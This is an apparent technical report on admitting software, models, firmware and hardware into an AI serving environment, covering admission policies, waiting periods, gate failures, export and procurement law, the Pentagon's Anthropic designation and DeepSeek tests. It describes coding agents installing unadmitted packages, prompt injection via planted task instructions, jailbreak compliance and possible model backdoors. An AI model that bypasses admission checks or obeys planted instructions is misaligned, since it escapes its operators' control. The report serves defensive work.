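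**Network limits reduce what one device can affect.** An implant that can't send anything out is much less valuable to a spy. The limits that the team already sets for its model servers and management controllers help here, as long as separate equipment enforces them, because a compromised server could ignore its own firewall. Server speed and outbound connections are also easy to monitor. In the invented case that Diamond and colleagues use to explain the risk, a company first suspects its new servers because they run 25% slower than the old ones and contact foreign addresses where it has no business.

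A Trojan like the one in the Ibex design also needs a hostile program on the machine to exploit it. The team should therefore run only admitted software on its model servers and keep its signing keys elsewhere.

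## Deciding, enforcing and handling what cannot be verified

A check on a component ends in a match, a mismatch or no result. After a mismatch, the team can simply refuse the component. Getting no result is more common and harder to deal with, because most models have no publisher's signature and many devices have no reference values. Without an admission policy written in advance, each engineer decides such cases alone, usually while somebody is waiting for the component. The safest default is to refuse everything that the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

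### A policy that refuses by default

Here is a short policy for the team with the Granite model. The periods are starting points that the team should adjust.

```
default: refuse

software package
  evidence    hash on the approved list, and either a build record
              from the expected repository and workflow, or a
              comparison with the tagged source
  signer      the identity on file for this package, or "none"
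  wait        7 days after publication
  max age     90 days
  exceptions  security lead; 14 days

model
  evidence    publisher's signature over all files; if unsigned,
              a confirmed account and a pinned revision; always a
              safe format, a template review and behavioural tests
  signer      the identity in the publisher's own documentation
  wait        7 days after the revision appeared
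  max age     180 days
  exceptions  security lead and model owner; 30 days

converted model
  evidence    in-house conversion of an admitted model, or an
              exact re-derivation; behavioural tests
  signer      the team's own conversion job
  max age     180 days
  exceptions  none in the trusted zone

dataset
  evidence    traced source and licence, signed root hash, poison tests
  signer      the data owner who took the fixed copy
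  max age     one training project
  exceptions  data owner and security lead; one training run

firmware and drivers
  evidence    maker's signature, no known serious flaw, and for
              firmware a measurement equal to a reference value
  signer      the device's maker
  max age     until the next restart
  exceptions  head of infrastructure; 90 days

server, board or GPU
  evidence    authorised seller, parts equal to the signed list
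  signer      the manufacturer's root certificate
  max age     1 year, or until the next repair
  exceptions  head of infrastructure; 90 days
```

"Wait" is the minimum age of the release, and "max age" is how old the evidence may be before the team has to repeat the checks. The gate applies the rules in this order:

```
admit(component, use):
  if the policy has no rule for this kind:      refuse
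  if the hash is on the withdrawn list:         refuse
  if the verifier does not answer:              refuse
  if the evidence meets the rule, is recent
     enough, and the wait is over:              admit
  if an unexpired exception names this hash
     and this use:                              admit until it expires
  otherwise:                                    refuse
```

The gate checks the withdrawn list before it checks exceptions, so an old exception can't readmit a component that turned out to be malicious. An exception covers one hash and one use. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes the same limits, plus an expiry date, for engineering approvals in general. The person who grants an exception shouldn't be the one who needs the component.

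The team has to decide how closely a signer's identity must match the expected one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed the release histories of packages with at least two keyless signatures and compared each signer with the earlier ones. Requiring an identical identity raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages, largely because the certificate also names the Git branch or tag, and the tag changes with each release. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. The team should therefore require the exact repository and workflow file but accept any release tag.

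### Through the gate

A component passes through the gate in seven steps:

1. Download it to a quarantine store that no production machine can read, and record its hash and source.
2. Verify the evidence that the policy requires.
3. Scan and test it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.
4. Sign an internal approval on a different machine.
5. Copy the component and its approval to the internal registry.
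6. Check the hash and the approval again when a server loads the component.
7. Withdraw the approval if the evidence changes.

Scanning at step 3 need not take much staff time. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a trial with 1,596 Python packages at a large software company. Even with a deliberately oversensitive scanner, security staff dismissed an average of 1.24 false alarms a day over 37 days.

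Step 4 needs its own machine because a malicious package can steal whatever it can reach while somebody installs or tests it. At its highest level, SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft on how organisations take in outside software, requires the signing key to be out of reach of every process that has run a dependency's code.

For the approval itself, the team can use a verification summary, a signed statement that a named verifier checked a component against a named policy. The servers can then rely on one short record instead of repeating every check. An invented summary for the Granite release might look like this:

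```
subject:             granite file list, sha256 7c41...9b
predicateType:       SLSA verification summary, version 1
verifier:            the team's admission gate
timeVerified:        2026-12-01 09:40 UTC
resourceUri:         registry.internal/models/granite
policy:              admission policy 14, sha256 e20d...5a
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED
```

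The last field reads "unevaluated" because IBM's signature gives no information about the build level of the training process. SLSA's *Verification summary* lists the checks the server must run on such a record. The server verifies the signature with a key it already holds, compares the subject with the hash of the actual files, and confirms that the format is as expected. It also checks that the key is authorized for this verifier, that the address in "resourceUri" is the one it loaded from, that the result is "PASSED", and that the level is acceptable. The address check prevents someone from reusing a test environment's approval in production.

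The format has no field for an expiry date, so the server has to calculate the approval's age from "timeVerified" and check the withdrawn list separately. SLSA also warns that a summary gives no protection if somebody has compromised the verifier. An attacker who controls the gate can approve anything, so the gate should have at least as much protection as the model servers.

Withdrawing a component at step 7 takes more than deleting a file. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found large numbers of malicious packages still on mirror sites around the world after PyPI had removed them. The team's own registry is also a mirror and can keep a copy in the same way. After adding the component's hash to the withdrawn list, the team should search its bills of materials for machines that run the component and for anything made from it, such as a model fine-tuned on a withdrawn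 dataset. It also has to restart the affected servers, because a program already in memory keeps running, and replace any password the component could have read.

### Google's gate and its Kubernetes relatives

Google has run a gate like this for more than a decade on Borg, the system that starts jobs in its data centres. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports a load of more than 4 billion containers a week, so high volume is not a reason to skip enforcement.

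Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system in which each service has a policy, and changing the policy requires a review like any other code change. By default, the code must come from a known place in Google's repository and be built by a system that signs a record of the build. When somebody submits a job, Borg's controller checks it against the policy before issuing the certificate that the job needs to identify itself to other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to run jobs.

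After a job starts, a program checks it against the current policies at least once a day and notifies its owner if it no longer complies. In an emergency, an engineer can override the gate but has to give a reason. The system logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team. Google's two accounts give no figures for blocked jobs or emergency overrides, so outsiders can't tell how often the gate has stopped an attack.

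Google's gate may not solve the team's problem, because Google designed it to guard against insiders and it works best on code that Google's engineers wrote and reviewed. Google says that it often lacks the same controls for each change made by outside developers, and that it uses other safeguards instead of pre-deployment review for iterative machine-learning work. The higher SLSA levels are also hard to reach for models because training is long, expensive and hard to isolate, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

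A smaller organisation can get a similar gate with Kubernetes, the common open-source system for running containers. Before Kubernetes creates anything, it can send the request to an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects it. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are widely used controllers, and Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes another called Kritis. Google's commercial version has an emergency override too. An operator invokes it by adding a "breakglass" note to the request, and the note appears in the audit log.

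A controller that checks container images normally doesn't check the files that a container downloads after it starts. A serving container with a valid signature can therefore fetch model weights from a public hub without the controller checking them. To prevent this, the team can have the serving program verify that the weights are approved before loading them, and block the container's access to everything except the internal registry.

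### When nobody can establish the origin

A refusal needn't end the matter. The team has five choices, roughly in order of preference:

| Choice | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain evidence | Ask the converter for the imatrix and settings | The supplier answers and the team can wait |
| Rebuild from verified inputs | Quantize IBM's signed weights in-house | The inputs are available and the process is repeatable |
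| Substitute | Use a signed model of similar quality | Alternatives exist |
| Isolate outside the zone | Try an anonymous model on a machine with no network or private data | Research and comparison |
| Refuse | Send back a server with unexplained parts | The component would reach secrets, and no other choice works |

Isolation is only safe if the results stay isolated too. If a researcher fine-tunes the production model on data that an unverified model generated, the unverified model has in effect entered the zone.

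The main objection is that refusing everything that cannot be verified would exclude much of the open-source work AI depends on. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had signed build provenance. According to SLSA itself, checking every dependency of every dependency this way "is not achievable across most of the open-source ecosystem".

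Even a mild rule can block legitimate packages and miss malicious ones. Since November 2025, users of pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, have been able to refuse any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. When Santos-Grueiro tried this on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule flagged only 17 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence of their own.

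The usual reply is to tighten the rules in stages. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe Google's progress as "a ladder to climb". Under the SLSA draft's three levels, an organisation first records every dependency, then configures one platform as the route for bringing dependencies in and signs the records, and finally blocks all other routes. Lees and Chuvakin advise starting in a dry-run mode, which logs what the gate would have refused but lets it through. They also warn that, in Google's early experience, monitoring alone left operations staff fixing problems instead of preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost immediately.

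A policy of refusing by default can also admit some unsigned items. The SLSA draft recognises three reasons for trusting a dependency: a signed statement from its maker, a distribution channel that the organisation already trusts, and the organisation's own examination. Under its policy, the team accepts an unsigned package after comparing it with its source, and an unsigned model from a confirmed account after a review. That keeps most open-source work available, but the team has to do the examination, which seems fair, since volunteers gave it the software for free.

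### How long to wait

A waiting period keeps out new releases until other people have had time to find any malware in them. Most installers now have a setting for this. Willison lists seven, including npm and pip, that added or improved the setting between September 2025 and February 2026.

AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* gives the time that malicious releases stayed available in five recent attacks:

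| Attack | Time available |
|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | 2–3 hours |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026 | 93 minutes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes |
| node-ipc, May 2026 | Under 24 hours |

A one-day wait would have avoided all five, even though several of the packages had valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro examined 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining one.

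These few hours matter more for teams that install more often. If a release is online for 3.1 hours, a machine that installs the latest version once a day, at a random time, has a 13% chance of getting it. A build system that installs the latest version ten times a day, also at random times, has about a 75% chance.

By the same figures, a three-day wait would have worked as well as seven days. PyPI's *Incident report litellm telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) also uses three days in its example. But the 41 releases were attacks on existing packages, many of them popular and watched by many people. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found one npm package that went undetected for 1,216 days after somebody took over the abandoned project. Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on detection times in GitHub's advisory database.

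Seven days is the most common waiting period in practice. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Of these, 135 adopted Dependabot's waiting-period feature in its first ten months, and 64.3% of the general delays they set were seven days. A seven-day wait is reasonable for the team, which rarely needs a new feature in its serving library within a week.

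A team that waits seven days before admitting new releases may need a security fix much sooner. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, within hours of its publication. A team that waited seven days for the fix would have been exposed throughout the worst week of attacks. The policy therefore needs a fast but narrow route for security fixes, because an attacker can label a malicious release as one.

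The AWS post shows how easily an exception to the waiting period can become too broad. Its sample Python script looks up the version that fixes a known flaw and skips the wait only for that version. Its npm script skips the wait and installs the latest version. If a package had an old, minor flaw and an attacker had just published a malicious release, a team that ran the npm script would install the malware. AWS presents the scripts as demonstrations only. The security lead should waive the wait only for the exact version that an independent advisory names as the fix, and only after somebody has compared the package with its source.

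A waiting period doesn't always block new releases. By default, pnpm waits one day before installing a new release, but installs it sooner if no older version fits the request. The wait becomes strict only when the user sets it explicitly. AWS notes that in npm and pip, the wait doesn't apply to versions already fixed in a lockfile, the project's list of exact package versions. If a developer without a waiting period adds a malicious release to the lockfile, everyone who installs from that file gets it immediately.

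A fair objection is that waiting only works if others don't wait. Automated scanners examine new packages without installing them in production, so much of the detection would continue even if everyone waited a week. But a victim whose machine had malfunctioned raised the alarm about LiteLLM in March, so some attacks would probably take longer to discover. A week's wait also fails against attacks that stay hidden for longer, such as the xz backdoor, which went undetected for about five weeks.

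### How gates fail

A gate can be in place and still let almost anything through. The team can look for the signs of common failures, and it can also test for each of them on purpose:

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gate accepts any valid signature | Unrelated signers for one package in the log | Submit a harmless package signed from a personal account |
| It admits components while the verifier is down | More components started than the verifier checked | Switch off the verifier in a test cluster |
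| Files change after the check | A different hash at loading | Change one byte of an admitted test file |
| Exceptions never expire | Exceptions without an owner or end date | Try to load a component after its exception has ended |
| AI agents install packages themselves | Files missing from the bill of materials; connections to public registries | Ask an agent to install an unlisted package |

In Kubernetes, one setting determines what happens when the admission controller doesn't respond. With "Fail", Kubernetes rejects the request, and with "Ignore", it lets the request through. Gatekeeper's standard installation has long used "Ignore", so unless the team changes the setting, requests go through unchecked by Gatekeeper whenever the controller is down. An attacker could exploit this by overloading the controller. With "Fail", an outage of the controller blocks every new deployment, including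 repairs. The team should run several copies of the controller and make sure that it can restart without its own approval.

If the gate approves a name such as "granite-latest" instead of a hash, the files under that name can change after the check. The server should therefore load files by hash and verify the hash just before use.

Exceptions tend to become too broad as well as permanent. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that had switched on pnpm's rule about weaker evidence. More than a third exempted some releases, and 290 exempted whole packages. The rule blocked version 0.30.3 of axios, a genuine release that the maintainers had published by hand. Anyone who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in 0.30.4, which came from an attacker.

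AI agents add a newer way to bypass admission checks. A coding agent that lacks a package may install it without anyone deciding to admit it. Reviewing the agent's tools beforehand doesn't solve this. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a 2026 paper on the packages of instructions and scripts that agents load, describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requested a Python package without fixing the version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the script would fetch it on its next run. The paper points out that a reviewer couldn't have found the attack, because nothing malicious existed yet.

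Pinning the versions prevents this, but a team can't count on an agent to do so every time. Enforcing the rule on the network is more reliable. If the agent's machine can reach only the internal registry, any attempt to download an unlisted package fails, and the agent has to request the package's admission like everyone else. The agent must not be able to approve its own request or edit the policy.

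### Strictness and RAND's security levels

How strict the policy should be depends on who might attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND define five security levels for protecting weights from theft. Theft is a different problem from tampering, but the two meet at the gate, because a malicious package on a model server can copy the weights and send them out. RAND defines the attackers in this table, while the last column suggests admission rules to match:

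| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Suitable admission rules |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Known publishers, safe file formats, fixed versions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The policy above, with enforcement on servers that hold private data |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | The policy everywhere, and two people for each exception |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | No exceptions on machines that hold the weights; in-house builds; hardware checks on delivery |
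| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | Independent rebuilds of all software, and hardware inspection with the makers' help |

Anyone can download Granite, so IBM's original weights don't need protection from theft. The team's fine-tuned weights and its customers' prompts are worth stealing, so SL2 or SL3 is probably the right target. A company needs SL4 or SL5 if a foreign government would want its weights.

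RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would require help from governments. The SL5 Task Force has since begun working out what the level would require in practice, including for the supply chain. An attacker at this level could plant an employee at a supplier or alter a chip's design. A buyer's admission policy can't detect either, so work on SL5 has to extend to suppliers.

### A complete admission

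Suppose the team now puts its model and server through the policy. The details are invented, but they follow the bill of materials from the earlier example:

| Component | What the gate finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The converter's quantized file | No list of inputs and no exact re-derivation | Refused |
| IBM's original Granite release | Valid signature from the expected identity over all files; tests passed | Admitted for 180 days |
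| The team's own 8-bit copy | Made from the admitted release; all inputs on record; tests passed | Admitted for 180 days |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Identical to the files IBM signed | Admitted with the model |
| Serving library, newest version | Correct build record, but only three days old | Held for four more days |
| Serving library, previous version | Same identity, six weeks old, no known serious flaw | Admitted for 90 days |
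| A compiled package it needs | No attestation, and nobody can match the compiled code to its source | Exception for 14 days while the team builds it from source |
| A parsing package requested by a coding agent | Published yesterday, not on the approved list | Refused for now |
| GPU driver | Valid signature from the manufacturer | Admitted until the next restart |
| GPU firmware | Report matches NVIDIA's reference values | Admitted until the next restart |
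| Management controller firmware | Maker's signature valid, but no reference value | Exception for 90 days, on a separate network |
| Server board and GPUs | Authorised reseller; all parts match the platform certificate | Admitted for a year |

The server can start, with two exceptions that have owners and end dates. The team has replaced the component it knew least about, the converter's file, which took a download and some processor time. The management controller is the weakest remaining part, and the team relies on the separate network to limit the damage if the controller's firmware turns out to be bad.

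Suppose that three weeks later an advisory reports a serious flaw in the admitted version of the serving library and names a fixed version, published that morning. The team adds the old version's hash to the withdrawn list, so no server can load that version again. The security lead waives the waiting period for the fixed version after a colleague compares it with its source and finds no unexplained files. The gate tests it, signs a new verification summary and puts it in the registry. The servers restart that afternoon with the fixed version, and the log records who waived the waiting period, for which hash and why.

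## Laws and government orders on origin

A component can pass every check in the team's policy and still be illegal to use or sell. Some laws require evidence about a component, such as a list of its parts. Others exclude a supplier or a country regardless of the evidence. IBM's Granite model is unlikely to cause the team legal trouble, but the memory chips in the team's server could become a problem if the team supplies the US government.

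### Rules that require evidence

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and hardware products sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same | Secure design, updates, an SBOM and care with outside components | From 11 December 2027 |
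| EU AI Act, training data | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of the training data | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for older models |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Protect against poisoned data and models, among other attacks | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
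| US software-assurance policy | Federal agencies | Set their own requirements according to risk | Since 23 January 2026 |

The team would become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sold a product containing Granite, but not if it only ran Granite internally. It would then have to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. This applies even if the flaw is in somebody else's library, so the team needs to know which of its products contain that library.

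The Act's SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, which is less than the voluntary CISA guidance of July 2026 recommends. The manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its technical file. Regulators can ask for it, but customers have no automatic right to see it, so buyers should still ask for an SBOM in the contract. Manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" with third-party components, including open-source ones. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to check origin, although it doesn't prescribe signatures or build records.

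The AI Act's training-data summary is much less detailed than the training records discussed earlier. Providers use the European Commission's template to list the main datasets and, for scraped data, the top 10% of web domains by volume. They don't have to include hashes, so an outsider can't match the summary to particular files. The whole summary would count as "declared" in the team's bill of materials. It could still help the team find out whether a model used a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. The duty to provide a summary covers open models too, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on this duty only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the team won't use that much.

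The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It can't require these measures to succeed, because no known test reliably finds a well-made backdoor.

The United States has moved away from a uniform rule. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to have software producers attest on a form that they followed secure development practices. OMB withdrew that policy on 23 January 2026. Each agency now sets its own requirements for software and hardware, and may still ask for the form or an SBOM. The loss of evidence is limited, because the form was a producer's promise about its general practices and wasn't tied to any particular file. But suppliers may now get different demands from different agencies.

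### Rules that exclude a supplier or country

Section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products and services that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes chips for other firms, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027 and doesn't require agencies to remove equipment they already have.

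To comply with an exclusion rule, a supplier needs records of where the chips in its products came from. The brand on a memory module may belong to a company that bought the chips elsewhere, and a platform certificate that names the module's maker may not name the chip maker.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets the government issue orders against particular products or suppliers. An interagency council recommends an order, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence issues it for the agencies under their authority. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. The first public order, in September 2025, barred products of Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, from certain intelligence contracts. The Act also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier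 from that agency's purchases.

Governments began restricting products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. Australia and Taiwan banned them from government systems, and several US agencies and states blocked the company's app. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and by certain other companies linked to countries such as China and Russia. The act allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. It also requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering tampering and data poisoning.

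Derived models make such bans hard to apply. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 under its own name. Lawyers would have to decide whether a ban on AI "developed by" DeepSeek covers that model, but the question won't come up unless the bill of materials records that the model was derived from R1.

China restricts foreign chips in similar ways. In 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the US memory maker Micron, citing security problems that it didn't describe. In July 2025 the regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no test results. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

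### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most disputed exclusion of 2026 concerns an American company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes:

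| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

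The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", and that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He described the model as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's increasing hostility in the press and its questions about Claude's use in an operation.

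Anthropic replied with evidence that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model, once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government didn't rebut this evidence. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government then dropped its claim about live access and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update.

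This is possible in principle, but any model supplier could do it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Rita Lin found that the remaining difference was "trust", which the Pentagon said it had lost partly because of Anthropic's public criticism.

She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic due process and misused section 3252, which she interpreted as aimed at covert acts. She also found that the Pentagon hadn't seriously considered milder measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was himself negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in his memo, he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

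Hegseth's announcement also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed this. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference with military purchasing during a war. In September the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain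 Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that its motives didn't matter.

That result depends on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, with or without bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as covering deceptive, deliberately subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would apply to any contractor willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive.

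The different wording explains only part of why the courts disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, while Lin found that the designation was retaliation for them. The D.C. Circuit also relied on Anthropic's ability to train the model and supply updates, and on its past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

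The FASCSA designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

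Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products, directly or through others, because their contracts may require them to report or stop that use. An AI BOM that lists outside services would make those uses much easier to find.

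In a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces, Michael called Anthropic a risk because its terms forbid uses that the Pentagon and its suppliers need, such as weapons development. So the designation shouldn't count as evidence that somebody tampered with Claude.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a real concern for a military buyer, which can reasonably refuse such terms and choose another supplier. Lin's judgment left the Pentagon free to do that, which makes it harder to see why the designation was necessary.

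### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion by origin point out that a buyer's tests may not detect a backdoor in model weights or a swapped cell in a chip. They argue that a buyer who can't examine a component well enough has to consider who could have altered it and what pressure they were under.

Some governments can put heavy pressure on manufacturers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese rules from 2021 also require companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. An honest Chinese manufacturer might therefore have to help an attacker, and its products would still carry a valid signature.

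Exclusion is also easy to apply if the origin is known. An agency with thousands of purchases a year can't test every device in a laboratory, and a clean test result gives little assurance about a product that will receive firmware updates from the same supplier for five years.

### The case against exclusion

The main objection to origin bans is that a supplier's country is a poor indicator of tampering. Excluding companies from hostile countries would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM or TanStack, which used stolen credentials or a hijacked release process at accepted suppliers. The test keys behind PKfail came from an American firmware company. A ban can also give buyers false confidence in the remaining suppliers if they relax other checks.

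Open weights also weaken the argument about state pressure. DeepSeek's app sends prompts to a company subject to Chinese law, but someone who runs the downloaded weights on a machine without a network connection sends the company nothing, and the files can't change unless the user replaces them. Isolation doesn't make the output trustworthy, though, which matters most when the model writes code for use elsewhere.

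Governments can also use exclusion for purposes other than security. Lin found that the Pentagon had used it to punish criticism, although the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the second designation. China's chip restrictions help Chinese chip makers, whether or not the restrictions improve security. When a government withholds its evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from trade policy or retaliation.

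### What the tests of DeepSeek show

The evidence that governments cite most often comes from CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with leading US models:

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents following malicious instructions planted in their task | 12 times as likely, on average | Baseline |
| Complying with openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
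| Repeating false or misleading Chinese government narratives | 4 times as often | Baseline |

The first two results are a good reason to keep these DeepSeek models away from tools and sensitive data, but they aren't evidence of tampering, because a developer that put less effort into safety training would produce the same pattern. The third result suggests state influence, but China openly requires its public AI services to follow political rules, which could explain the result without a secret change. CAISI's results don't rule out a backdoor, because ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. They also apply only to the tested models, all from 2025.

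In a test published in November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant political details to some of the requests. Without such details, about 19% of the answers contained serious vulnerabilities. When the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This looks like a backdoor with a trigger, but CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had planted one. It suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules.

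The flawed code matters more to a buyer than its cause. The same test works on a model from any country, and the team could run it on Granite using details from its own customers' work.

Exclusion makes most sense for components that a buyer can't inspect and that need a continuing relationship with the supplier, such as management controllers, network equipment and hosted models. It makes much less sense for a fixed file of weights on an isolated research machine. An organisation that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service has good reason to exclude suppliers that the service can compel to cooperate, even without evidence against those suppliers.

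The team can make legal exclusions a separate rule in its admission policy, applied before the technical checks, and record the statute or order behind each exclusion and the date someone last confirmed it. If a court overturns an order, the team can then remove the exclusion without guessing whether a failed test was also a reason for it.
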